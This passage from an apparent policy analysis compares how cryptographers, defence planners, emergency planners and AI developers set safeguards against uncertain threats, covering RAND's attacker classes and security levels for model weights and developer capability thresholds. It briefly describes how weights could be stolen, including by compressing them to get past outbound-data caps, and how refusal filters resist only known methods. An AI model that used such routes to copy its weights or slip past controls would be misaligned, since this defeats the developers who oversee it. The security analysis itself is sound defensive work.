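tests. No forecast of computing speed would have revealed this, and NIST's range of quantum computers had no bearing on it. The designers had a wide margin on the number of steps and none against a better method, much as Fukushima's owner kept raising its wave height for the wrong source of earthquakes.

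The damage was small because the competition was still running. NIST had already selected other algorithms for its first standards and was only considering SIKE as an additional one. David Jao, one of SIKE's inventors, told The Hacker News (2022) that some other isogeny schemes did not rely on SIDH and, as far as anyone knew, were not directly affected by the attack. But experts had studied SIDH for eleven years without noticing that a theorem from 1997 would break it.

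A hybrid scheme, which NIST's new guidance allows, encrypts with an old method and a new one together, so an attacker has to break both. If a hospital had combined SIKE with elliptic curves, the elliptic curves would still have protected its data after the 2022 attack on SIKE, though not against a future quantum computer.

AI may now speed up the search for such shortcuts. According to Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*, Anthropic announced around the start of December 2026 that an unreleased Claude model had found a new approach to some of the lattice mathematics behind two of the main post-quantum standards. Anthropic described no practical break but was somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run. Outside cryptographers who assessed the work said an attack based on it would need unrealistic computing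 resources, and advised organisations to continue migrating to post-quantum cryptography. The US National Security Agency stressed that being able to replace an algorithm matters as much as its strength.

### Which AI safeguards can borrow the method

Cryptographers can limit what an attacker can do because anyone can calculate how much computation a key search takes, and each bit the defender adds to the key doubles that amount. A cipher is also small and completely specified, so outsiders can attack exactly what the defender uses and prove success by producing the key. AES has withstood such attempts for about 25 years, which is the main reason to think no shortcut exists.

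Some protections for AI systems are cryptographic and have the same margin. A developer can encrypt a model's stored weights, or sign its software so that computers reject altered copies. Neither one unskilled agent nor a thousand skilled ones could search 2¹²⁸ keys. But the skilled agents may well be better at stealing the key from an administrator's laptop, or at copying the weights from memory while the model is running, and a longer key would not prevent either.

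A cap on outgoing data shares some of these conditions. If a model's weights fill 1,000 gigabytes and the hardware lets out one gigabyte a day, copying them uncompressed takes 1,000 days, however skilled the intruder is. But the time needed is only proportional to the amount of data, so an intruder who compresses the weights to a tenth of their size needs 100 days. The developer cannot tighten the cap much without cutting off paying customers. Formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification, can rule out whole classes of attack if the specification is right.

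Filters and refusal training, which are meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, meet almost none of the conditions. Nobody can calculate how many attempts it should take to get past them, and developers have no easy adjustment that would double that number. If a red team works for 1,000 hours without success, the developer learns only that the defence resists the methods the team tried. In July 2022, cryptographers likewise knew only that SIKE had resisted the methods tried so far, and the next method broke it in an hour.

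## How armed forces and governments derive capabilities from many scenarios

The outcome of a war may depend on terrain, allies, warning time and morale as much as on weapons, so defence planners cannot sum up an enemy in a single number, the way cryptographers often sum up an attacker. For most of the cold war, the US Department of Defense responded by picking one very strong enemy and building forces to beat it. In 2001 it officially adopted capabilities-based planning. Planners using this method consider many possible conflicts, work out what their forces would need to do in each, and buy the most useful abilities they can afford. Civil emergency planners have used versions of this method, and in 2026 a small group of researchers tried it on AI.

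### From one large enemy to many circumstances

In *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002), a RAND monograph written for the US Department of Defense, Paul Davis calls the older method of planning around the Soviet threat a trick that worked reasonably well for decades. Defence secretaries knew that their forces would also fight elsewhere, but the Soviet Union threatened the United States on land, at sea, in the air and in space, so a force that could face it could cope with most other enemies. In the 1990s the department planned instead for two regional wars, against Iraq and North Korea, and assumed that each country would have a larger army than seemed likely.

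The plans were cautious in assuming a larger enemy, but optimistic about time and supplies. A large army takes time to assemble, which gives warning, and the scenarios let American forces use bases they had already stocked. Davis concludes that no single scenario can test every capability a force needs.

In its *Quadrennial Defense Review Report*, published on 30 September 2001, the Department of Defense announced that it would focus more on how an enemy might fight and less on who the enemy was or where the war would take place. The department said it could not know who would threaten the United States decades ahead, but it could anticipate the capabilities an adversary might use. DVIDS's *QDR Must Assess Different Risks, Official Says* reports that a defence official considered lists of potential enemies immaterial.

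The break with the past was less sharp than this suggests. A US Army War College study written before the review dates the move towards capabilities to the early 1990s. Davis also rejects the usual contrast with "threat-based" planning, arguing that nobody proposed spending nearly $400 billion a year on insurance against abstract dangers. He objects instead to relying on one or two detailed scenarios. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) likewise attributes the shortcomings of the older analysis more to its single scenarios than to its use of threats.

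### From scenarios to forces

Davis's procedure starts with a long list of conflicts, each described in a phrase. His list has 15, from a Chinese attack on Taiwan to an American operation against drug lords in Latin America. The list serves only to widen the range of possibilities, because a phrase like "North Korea invades South Korea" omits almost everything that would decide the war.

The planner then expands each conflict into a scenario space, which is in effect an envelope for that war. Its parameters fall into six groups:

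- the political setting, including allies and warning time
- each side's aims and strategy
- the size and type of the forces
- how well those forces fight
- terrain and weather
- other assumptions, such as how fast armies move

Next the planner looks for difficult operations that matter in many of these conflicts and that the armed services would not prepare for unless pushed. Davis names seven, including halting an invading army immediately and destroying vehicles that carry missiles. He leaves out air superiority because the Air Force will pursue it anyway.

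For each operation, the planner sets a measure of success and tests different forces across the scenario space. Davis's main example is stopping an armoured invasion from the air within 100 km, roughly the depth of Kuwait. A simplified version of the calculation, which leaves out reinforcements, gives the distance the invader covers as

*D = V × (T + Z / (N × k))*,

where *V* is the invader's speed, *T* the number of days before aircraft can get past the air defences, *Z* the number of vehicles they must destroy to stop the advance, *N* the number of aircraft, and *k* the number of vehicles each destroys per day.

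Suppose an invading army moves at 35 km a day and stops after losing 1,000 vehicles. The defender has 200 aircraft that can attack after one day, each destroying four vehicles a day. The army advances about 79 km, so the defence succeeds. If the air defences hold out for five days instead, the army advances 219 km. Doubling the number of aircraft would reduce that only to 197 km, because the army has already covered 175 km before the first attack. A planner who tested only the one-day delay might buy more aircraft, when a faster way past the air defences would shorten the advance far more.

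Davis breaks the operation into four components: deploying forces and supplies, establishing command and intelligence, getting past air defences, and attacking the army. The operation fails if any one fails. He specifies what each component must achieve but not how, so stealth aircraft, long-range missiles and attacks on radar sites can all compete as ways to get past air defences.

The final step is to choose within a budget. Davis illustrates this with invented figures for six purchases, scoring each from 0 to 10 for its effect in two classes of war, on force management, and on allies and potential enemies. The existing force scores 5 in every category. The table gives the weighted averages and Davis's ratio of score to cost. The last column instead divides each purchase's improvement over the existing force by its cost, since the department already has that force.

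| Option | Score | Cost ($ billion) | Score per $ billion | Improvement per $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small smart bombs | 6.2 | 0.05 | 123 | 23 |
| Standing joint headquarters | 6.8 | 0.25 | 27 | 7.0 |
| Support for independent brigades | 7.1 | 0.30 | 24 | 6.9 |
| Extra F-22 squadron | 6.2 | 0.60 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Command and intelligence, package 1 | 6.4 | 1.00 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Command and intelligence, package 2 | 7.0 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.0 |

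Both ratios give the same order, but the headquarters and the brigades are nearly tied on the second, so a small change in the weights could reverse their order. The F-22 squadron would rank below the bombs under any weights, because the bombs have the same score in every area at a twelfth of the cost.

### Does the method produce wish lists?

Critics often say that capabilities-based planning yields unranked wish lists. Almost any weapon would be useful in some imaginable war, so a planner who no longer has to name an enemy can justify almost anything. USNI News' *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (2015), an opinion essay, similarly argues that a weapon needed only "the most tenuous link to operations" to qualify. It also quotes Sharon Burke, an assistant secretary of defence, who took capabilities-based planning to mean that planners no longer knew the enemy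 but "wanted really big weapons programs, anyway."

The essay's main example is a short-range stealth fighter. It could have been very useful in Europe in 1990, where there were plenty of protected airfields. In a war with China, its only viable base would be Okinawa, which is within reach of a large missile force, and range and payload would matter much more than stealth. The essay argues that planners can see this only by studying a particular enemy in a particular place, and it names four enemies: China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

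The example is a good argument against a generic battlefield, but Davis does not propose one. His list includes a Chinese attack on Taiwan, and the scenario space for that attack would cover bases and distances. A list of four states would also have missed al-Qaeda and the Taliban, which the essay mentions among the enemies that American planning failed to deter. The essay's model of good planning is the army built in the 1980s to fight the Soviet Union in central Europe, but that army proved itself against Iraq in 1991.

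Davis answers the criticism that the method ranks nothing by pointing out that his definition of it includes choosing within a budget, which rules out preparing for everything conceivable. His table ranks its options, though he concedes that no rigorous procedure can set the weights and that senior officials have to use their judgement. He also warns against ranking by how likely each war is. Some wars may be unlikely because the United States is prepared for them, so cutting a capability because nobody has needed it could make a war more likely.

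The criticism is fairer when applied to planners who skip the later steps, because a list of capabilities without tests or costs is a wish list, however many scenarios went into it. Davis himself found that the department had widened its list of threats but still based its big studies on single, very detailed scenarios. GAO's *Quadrennial Defense Review* (2002), a report on how the department had run the 2001 review, called for better analysis in future reviews.

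### When the enemy outgrows the design

A new weapon takes years to develop, and by the time it is ready the enemy may be stronger than the weapon's designers assumed. American weapons programmes watch for this using critical intelligence parameters. Each is a performance value for a foreign weapon or force, such as a missile's range or the distance at which a radar can detect an aircraft. Programme staff and intelligence analysts choose values that would seriously threaten the new weapon's effectiveness if the enemy exceeded them. The analysts then monitor foreign developments, and if they find a breach, the programme must review whether to change its design, requirements or tactics.

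Suppose, using invented figures, that an aircraft is designed to fire from 200 km away because the enemy's missiles reach only 150 km. The programme might set the parameter at 180 km. A new missile with a range of 185 km could not yet reach the aircraft, but it would trigger a review while there was still some time to respond.

A critical intelligence parameter is a signpost for one particular design, so whoever receives the warning knows which assumption may no longer hold. The hospital could use one for its automatic disconnection system, which has to work before an intruder locks the files. If the system needs two minutes, the hospital might review it as soon as anyone demonstrates an attack that takes less than five. Somebody has to measure how long attacks take. Intelligence services can observe missile tests, and evaluators can test a public AI model, but neither can easily observe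 a model that a criminal has modified in private.

### Fifteen scenarios for American emergencies

The US Department of Homeland Security applied capabilities-based planning to civil emergencies in its Target Capabilities List of September 2007. Officials used 15 national planning scenarios to derive the abilities that emergency services and governments would need. Mengesha and colleagues point out in their AI study that 12 of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list towards that threat. The other three were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane.

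If officials had ranked capabilities by the share of scenarios that required them, one needed in every terrorist attack but no natural disaster would have scored 80 per cent, while one needed in all three natural disasters but no terrorist attack would have scored 20 per cent. Adding another bombing scenario would have widened that gap, because it depended on the number of scenarios of each type and not on how often hurricanes happen or how many people they kill.

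Such a skew does limited damage because many capabilities work in both kinds of emergency. A city that can treat hundreds of injured people after a bombing can also treat them after an earthquake. The skew is most likely to weaken capabilities that are useful only in the neglected emergencies.

Mengesha and colleagues also criticise the list for relying on scenarios from the mid-2000s long after the threats had changed. They describe it as if it were still in use, but the Federal Emergency Management Agency replaced it in 2011 with a set of core capabilities.

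### Britain's influenza plan

In its 2017 public risk register, the British government expected an influenza pandemic to kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, and new infectious diseases to make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100. COVID-19 was a new disease that spread as widely as pandemic influenza. Planners had considered each feature but had not prepared for both together.

COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, which is well within the range that planners had allowed for in an influenza pandemic. But their planned response relied on assumptions about influenza, including one about how people without symptoms spread it. The country's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, was based on the assumption that nobody could stop the virus from spreading, so officials had prepared to treat the sick and keep services running. They had done much less to prepare for mass testing,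 contact tracing or a lockdown.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios instead of a single reasonable worst case. The Royal Academy of Engineering had given similar advice in a 2023 review of the government's method for assessing risks, and had called for more attention to how risks affect one another.

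The government now also tests its capabilities directly. According to Mengesha and colleagues, its National Capabilities Assessment of 2026 covered all 23 of the UK's response capabilities and included a red team for the first time. It supplements the national security risk assessment, which has stricter limits and excludes emerging risks more than two years away and anything less likely than once in 100,000 years. The public register treats AI as a chronic problem, so the UK could currently prepare for a sudden AI crisis only through the capabilities assessment.

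### A pilot for AI crises

In August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues published a pilot study of how a government could derive capabilities from AI scenarios. They started with six features, each with two possible values:

- whether few or many people have the AI capability (concentration)
- whether the harm is tangible
- whether AI systems have begun to improve themselves repeatedly
- whether the AI acts without human approval (autonomy)
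- whether anybody intends the outcome
- whether the person or group using the AI has the authority to do so

They then chose three features for each of four classes of threat. The table's last column gives the share of capability-scenario pairs in which they thought a government would need the capability but could not improvise it in time.

| Threat class | Features varied | Needed but impossible to improvise |
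|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Concentration, type of harm, self-improvement | 62% |
| Concentration of power | Intent, authority, autonomy | 57% |
| AI and biology | Intent, authority, concentration | 38% |
| AI and cyberattacks | Intent, concentration, autonomy | 36% |

Three features give eight combinations, so four classes should give 32 scenarios. But the paper describes its full table as 65 capabilities by 28 scenarios, and elsewhere compares 29 scenarios with the British government's, without explaining the differences. The results seem to come from 28 scenarios. One capability passed a test in 0.32 of them, which matches nine out of 28 after rounding, but no whole number out of 29 or 32. If 28 is right, at least four of the planned combinations are missing, which matters because the design was meant to cover them all.

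When several scenarios fitted a combination, the team kept the more severe ones. This suits a study of crises, but it biases the set towards severe futures.

The 65 capabilities each combine an action with something to act on, such as containing a deployed AI system. For each capability in each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, which the study calls gates:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
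- Deployable: could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it, because nothing else could realistically replace it?

The rater then scores effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. The rater goes through the scenario step by step to find when the government would act, which is the earliest point where the need has arisen, a well-meaning government would know that it should act, and the action could still reach its target. The rater also assumes that any capabilities the one being scored normally relies on are missing, and that those that build on it are available.

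Five decision rules turn the ratings into priorities. Under each rule, a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it meets the conditions in the table.

| Rule | Conditions |
|---|---|
| No regret | Applicable; effectiveness 2 or 3; side effects 1 or 2 |
| Strict effectiveness | Effectiveness 3; side effects 1 or 2 |
| Misuse-averse | Effectiveness 2 or 3; side effects 1 |
| Minimax | Necessary; effectiveness 2 or 3 |
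| Insurance against the worst | The minimax conditions, in scenarios that threaten human existence |

Despite their names, the no-regret and minimax rules don't compare the losses from different choices, unlike minimax regret and worst-case choice. The paper also defines the insurance rule in two ways. The definition used in the results covers only existential scenarios, while an earlier note also includes global catastrophes.

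### What the pilot found

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under nearly every rule. The exception was strict effectiveness, under which mobilising institutions scored only 0.04 and containing a deployed system came first with 0.32. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if a full study confirmed the overall pattern, a government could begin work before agreeing on its strategy.

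This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because four of the five rules accept an effectiveness score of 2. A capability that helps somewhat in most scenarios can therefore rank high under several of them. The one rule that requires a decisive effect produces a different ranking. A government would still have to choose between making many crises a little less bad and being able to stop a few.

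In some loss-of-control scenarios, the team rated 12 of the 13 capabilities as necessary. Davis's four components are similar, in that the whole operation fails if any one of them fails. If the ratings are right, a government with 11 of the 12 might be little better off than one with none, and ranking capabilities one at a time would be misleading. It would make more sense to compare complete packages, as Davis does when he tests whole forces.

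The team also looked for capabilities that only the very worst scenarios require. Nine of the 13 were already useful in global catastrophes. The other four were for containing computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. Protecting against the worst cases might therefore require only a few more capabilities, although the team had not yet graded the cyber scenarios for severity.

These findings come from the researchers' own ratings of 13 of the 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice. The researchers present the numbers as illustrations and do not claim they are representative. A complete table would have 1,820 pairs of capabilities and scenarios, each needing up to five judgements, so one person would have to make about 9,000 judgements. The researchers tried using language models as raters, but say that someone must first check the models against experts.

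Even a complete table would not be enough to choose specific safeguards. It might show that governments need to be able to contain a deployed AI system, but not how quickly, by what technical means or at what cost. It also would not show when to invest, because the method has no triggers. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) had earlier proposed a registry that could help with this. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would respond to the same set of scenarios, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would look for gaps in the plans and conflicts between them.

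The pilot's most practical recommendations are that governments decide in advance which institution will lead in each class of crisis, and check that that institution has working contacts with developers, suppliers and foreign regulators. These steps are inexpensive and don't depend heavily on the pilot's scores. Mengesha and colleagues cite research showing that officials built such networks in the middle of the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and the COVID-19 pandemic.

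### Scenarios for AI in 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, covers much more of society than the pilot does. It varies six uncertainties: AI capability, access to models, security, adoption, the effect on jobs, and international cooperation. In its "Slow Burn" scenario, progress slows and security measures contain most harms. Progress is also slow in "Open Frontier", but widely available models cause considerable disruption. In the next two scenarios, AI matches most people at most mental tasks. "Augmented Growth" has a boom and labour markets that adapt, while "Transformation Economy" has widespread job losses. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks, and systems that do not act as intended pose severe risks.

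The office chose these scenarios differently from the pilot's. For the original 2023 version, it combined five uncertainties, each with two extremes, into 32 combinations. It removed those that seemed incoherent, and experts voted for the five of the remaining 13 that they considered most varied and informative. The 2026 update kept the general approach but separated jobs from adoption, making six uncertainties. Removing combinations that seem incoherent makes the remaining scenarios more believable, but it can also exclude one that is actually possible. British planners would have faced a similar problem in judging a proposed scenario where a new disease spread like influenza.

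The office gives no likelihoods and assumes no new action by the UK government, so that departments can test their own policies against the scenarios. It leaves them to work out what each scenario would mean for their area. The report therefore deliberately proposes no specific safeguards.

Mengesha and colleagues used the five futures to check their set of crises. Each crisis could happen in at least two of the futures, but only about 14 per cent of the crises were compatible with Slow Burn. A government that bought everything the pilot recommended would be preparing mostly for faster progress.

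*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), considers whether AI progress could stall, slow, continue or accelerate by 2030, with variations on each trajectory. According to The Northlines, the paper concludes that all four are plausible, with outcomes ranging from a plateau near today's abilities to systems that broadly surpass people. The trajectories are intended as a baseline for analysing AI's development and effects. A planner could use them to set the range of capabilities to prepare for, but would have to derive the safeguards separately.

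RAND's "rideout" strategy starts from the aim of reducing the danger of a war over AI. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the measures that stabilised nuclear rivalry in the cold war. They propose investing mainly in making the country's AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and in developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The strategy is not meant to win a race to AGI or to slow one down. It comes closer to safeguards than the British and OECD scenarios do, but a defence department would still have to turn "resilience" into requirements, as Davis turned "halt the invasion" into a distance and a number of days.

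Other RAND work is more specific. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on crisis exercises built around a robot insurgency. Participants wanted the ability to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks rapidly, more resilient critical infrastructure, and a detailed response plan in place before such a crisis. These are close to things a government could order and test, but they come from a single scenario. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) considers a wider range of harms from AI accidents and sets out options for individuals, companies, infrastructure operators and governments. Jackson argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could grow over time into a decisive competitive one, which would give governments a reason to invest in resilience even if the worst scenarios never happen.

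## How AI developers use capability thresholds and attacker classes

The closest AI counterpart to a nuclear plant's design basis threat is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024) published as voluntary guidance for developers. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but running a stolen copy of such a model would cost less than a cent per thousand words.

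RAND described the thieves a developer might face and what it would take to stop them, but it didn't specify which thieves a particular model needs protection from. Developers have tried to decide this using capability thresholds, which are levels of AI capability at which they say stronger safeguards are necessary.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND grouped attackers by the people, money and time that a single operation can draw on.

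| Class | Typical attacker | People | Budget | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | 1 | up to $1,000 | days |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | 1 | up to $10,000 | weeks |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 10 | up to $1 million | months |
| 4 | Leading state agencies, in standard operations | 100 | up to $10 million | a year |
| 5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 | up to $1 billion | years |

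Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it, so the five classes are nested envelopes. By budget alone, the hospital's attacker with £50,000 would fall between the second and third classes.

This single scale is much cruder than the IAEA's form for nuclear attackers, and it fits insiders badly because an employee with a grudge may have access to the weights but almost no budget. RAND grouped insiders with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, and its third security level combines the measures needed against both. A developer that faces only one of the two would adopt some measures it does not need.

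To derive the defences, RAND listed 38 ways to get at the weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. Security experts helped it score how feasible each was for each attacker class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND then assigned each defence to the lowest security level at which the attack it was meant to stop scored above 1 for the matching attacker class. Eight attacks scored 1 for the first three classes but higher for the fourth or fifth, so a developer worried only about criminals could leave out defences against them. RAND adjusted the lists of defences after further consultations with the experts.

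The scores describe one operation against an average technology company, and an attacker who keeps trying has a better chance. RAND also warns that its estimates may be too low, because the most advanced intruders usually go undiscovered for years.

### What the security levels require

A developer reaches security level 1 (SL1) largely by using modern cloud services and standard precautions such as multi-factor login. For SL2 it must apply the industry's best practices everywhere. It keeps the model weights only on servers, logs every sensitive use of them and brings in outside reviewers. SL2 does not cover insiders, who remain among the biggest risks.

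At SL3, fewer people have access to the weights, and staff can use them only through software that makes copying difficult. SL3 also requires two independent layers of security. SL4 is designed for an attacker who knows many software flaws that nobody else has found, so the most important protections are built into hardware, including a limit on how fast data can leave. SL4 also requires four independent layers of security.

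SL5 requires eight layers. It also requires all copies except those that serve customers to be kept on a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies. Some measures could take years, so a developer that needs to reach several levels quickly has to start the slow measures before finishing the easy ones.

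The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. They also disagreed about whether to limit access to a few dozen people or fewer, and whether a cap on outgoing data would work without hurting legitimate use. A developer can therefore predict the protection it will get from SL2 much better than the protection it will get from SL4.

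Others have since extended the scheme. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts it to research ideas, which an employee can give away in a brief conversation, and lists 44 methods of attack. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt at detailed requirements for the top level. The Institute for Progress's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level.

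None of this obliges developers to act. RAND separately studied how regulators enforce security in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, and found that a working regime needs capable institutions, security requirements, compliance checks and a means of enforcement. Of these, the security levels provide only the requirements.

### Thresholds at three developers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the second if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon of that kind without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists in the world who know how. The third concerns AI systems that people trust with so much sensitive work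 that they could plausibly commit sabotage and make a later catastrophe much more likely.

The fourth is about automating research, and Anthropic has defined it more precisely. One way to meet it is for AI to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling the speed means making two ordinary years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow

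*9 × 9 = 81-fold*.

For each threshold, Anthropic has two lists of safeguards. One covers what it plans to do regardless of its competitors, and the other covers what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the fourth threshold, the industry list includes security of roughly SL4. Anthropic's own list includes ambitious research projects on security, close monitoring of its AI development and published reports on the risks, but not a commitment to SL4. A model can now cross a threshold without Anthropic being obliged to have the safeguards it thinks are needed there.

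The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and requires them during development as well for a Critical model.

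Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) also sets lower alert thresholds to give early warning. It recommends a RAND security level for each critical capability level, such as SL2 for a model that helps people with few resources make mass-casualty weapons, and SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. In its industry list, Anthropic similarly calls for protection against opportunistic theft (roughly what SL2 provides) at the first threshold and SL4 at the fourth.

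### Margins and forecasts in the European code

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closer to planning for a range of possible capabilities. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have. Signatories commit to defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. They must also add a safety margin to allow for later improvements to the model, tests that underestimate it, and safeguards that fail.

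The code also requires a developer to estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. The developer may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions.

The code does not fix the size of the margin, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose a developer tests every six months for a capability that doubles every four months. The capability could grow 2.8-fold between tests. If the test is about as imprecise as METR's was for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the true value could also be 2.2 times the central estimate. The margin then has to be about

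*2.8 × 2.2 ≈ 6*.

The developer would have to act when its test put the model at a sixth of the dangerous level, or earlier if the safeguards took time to install. Anthropic's early policy also had a sixfold buffer, but measured in effective compute. Anthropic (2026) states on its policy updates page that its tests in one area were never designed to establish that buffer, because the company could not make such predictions with confidence.

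| Scheme | What it sets | Range or single line |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's attacker classes | Who the defence must withstand | Five nested ranges |
| Anthropic's thresholds | When models call for stronger safeguards | Single lines, with no fixed margin |
| OpenAI's High and Critical | The same, in three areas | Two lines in each area |
| Google DeepMind's critical capability levels | The same, with recommended RAND levels | Single lines, with an earlier warning line |
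| EU code of practice | Tiers of risk | Lines with a required margin |
| EU code of practice | When a model will pass the next tier | May be a range of dates |

### Acting when nobody can rule a capability out

Developers have also found a way to make a single line behave somewhat like a range. Suppose tests show that a model's capability lies between *C(low)* and *C(high)*, and the threshold is *T*. A developer that waits for proof acts when *C(low)* passes *T*. One that cannot rule out the dangerous level acts as soon as

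*C(high) ≥ T*.

A developer that followed the cautious rule could have its safeguards in place nearly nine months before one that waited for proof. This again assumes that the test is as imprecise as METR's was and that the capability doubles every four months. If the range keeps its proportions, its top reaches any given threshold about four and a half months before the central estimate does, and its bottom about four and a half months after.

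An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed Anthropic to release a model under its ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the policy's capability thresholds. Otherwise, Anthropic had to apply stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

Under the rule, the developer must still judge whether it has ruled out a capability. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like." It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This is a sensible way to handle doubt, because the threshold matters less if the developer starts work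 before a model reaches it.

### Five decisions

| Date | Model | Level | What the developer knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3, for weapons | Could not rule the threshold out |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | High, in biology | No definitive evidence; a precaution |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | High, in cybersecurity | No definitive evidence; a precaution |
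| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Critical, in cybersecurity | Concluded that the model had met the threshold |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic, no single model | Automated AI research | Expected future models to meet the threshold |

Anthropic's May 2025 announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, describes a set of filters aimed narrowly at help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also describes security measures against theft of the model weights, including limits on the amount of outbound data.

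Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the range of attackers that security had to withstand. Its ASL-3 standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. The change extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and no company can easily stop such people. But Anthropic weakened the requirement just before it took effect, which creates the same kind of appearance that GAO criticised when the NRC revised the threat that nuclear plants must defend against.

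OpenAI made its first two decisions in much the same way, in the system cards (published safety reports) for the two models. For the third, however, it first warned on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further tests had settled the question by showing that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

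The confirmation came 25 days after the warning and less than seven months after OpenAI first rated a model High in cybersecurity. If the safeguards for a Critical model take longer than seven months to build, a developer that starts building them when its models reach High will be late. OpenAI might have had to start while its models were still below both thresholds.

Anthropic's decision of November 2026 rested on a forecast, which its policy allows because the company may "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing with the US financial regulator in which Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called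 that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the assessment was about one model and the filing was about where the company's research was heading.

Some outside evidence supported the forecast. METR had just reviewed internal data at Anthropic's invitation and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic's threshold instead depends on how the pace compares with the fastest the company had sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and on whether automation is plausibly the cause.

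Under the July policy, few consequences follow automatically when a model crosses this threshold. If Anthropic redacts important parts of its next risk report, it must give an outside reviewer a fuller version. Anthropic must also delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. That would be hard to show because OpenAI and Google are so close.

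### Was the precaution over biology worth its cost?

Developers who apply safeguards when they are unsure whether a model is dangerous will sometimes apply them unnecessarily. A randomised trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, provides some evidence on whether the safeguards of 2025 were needed. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to have either internet access alone or internet access and AI models. Both groups attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus.

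About four of the 77 people in the group with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five of the 76 in the other group (6.6 per cent). These numbers are too small to show whether AI helped, since a rough 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

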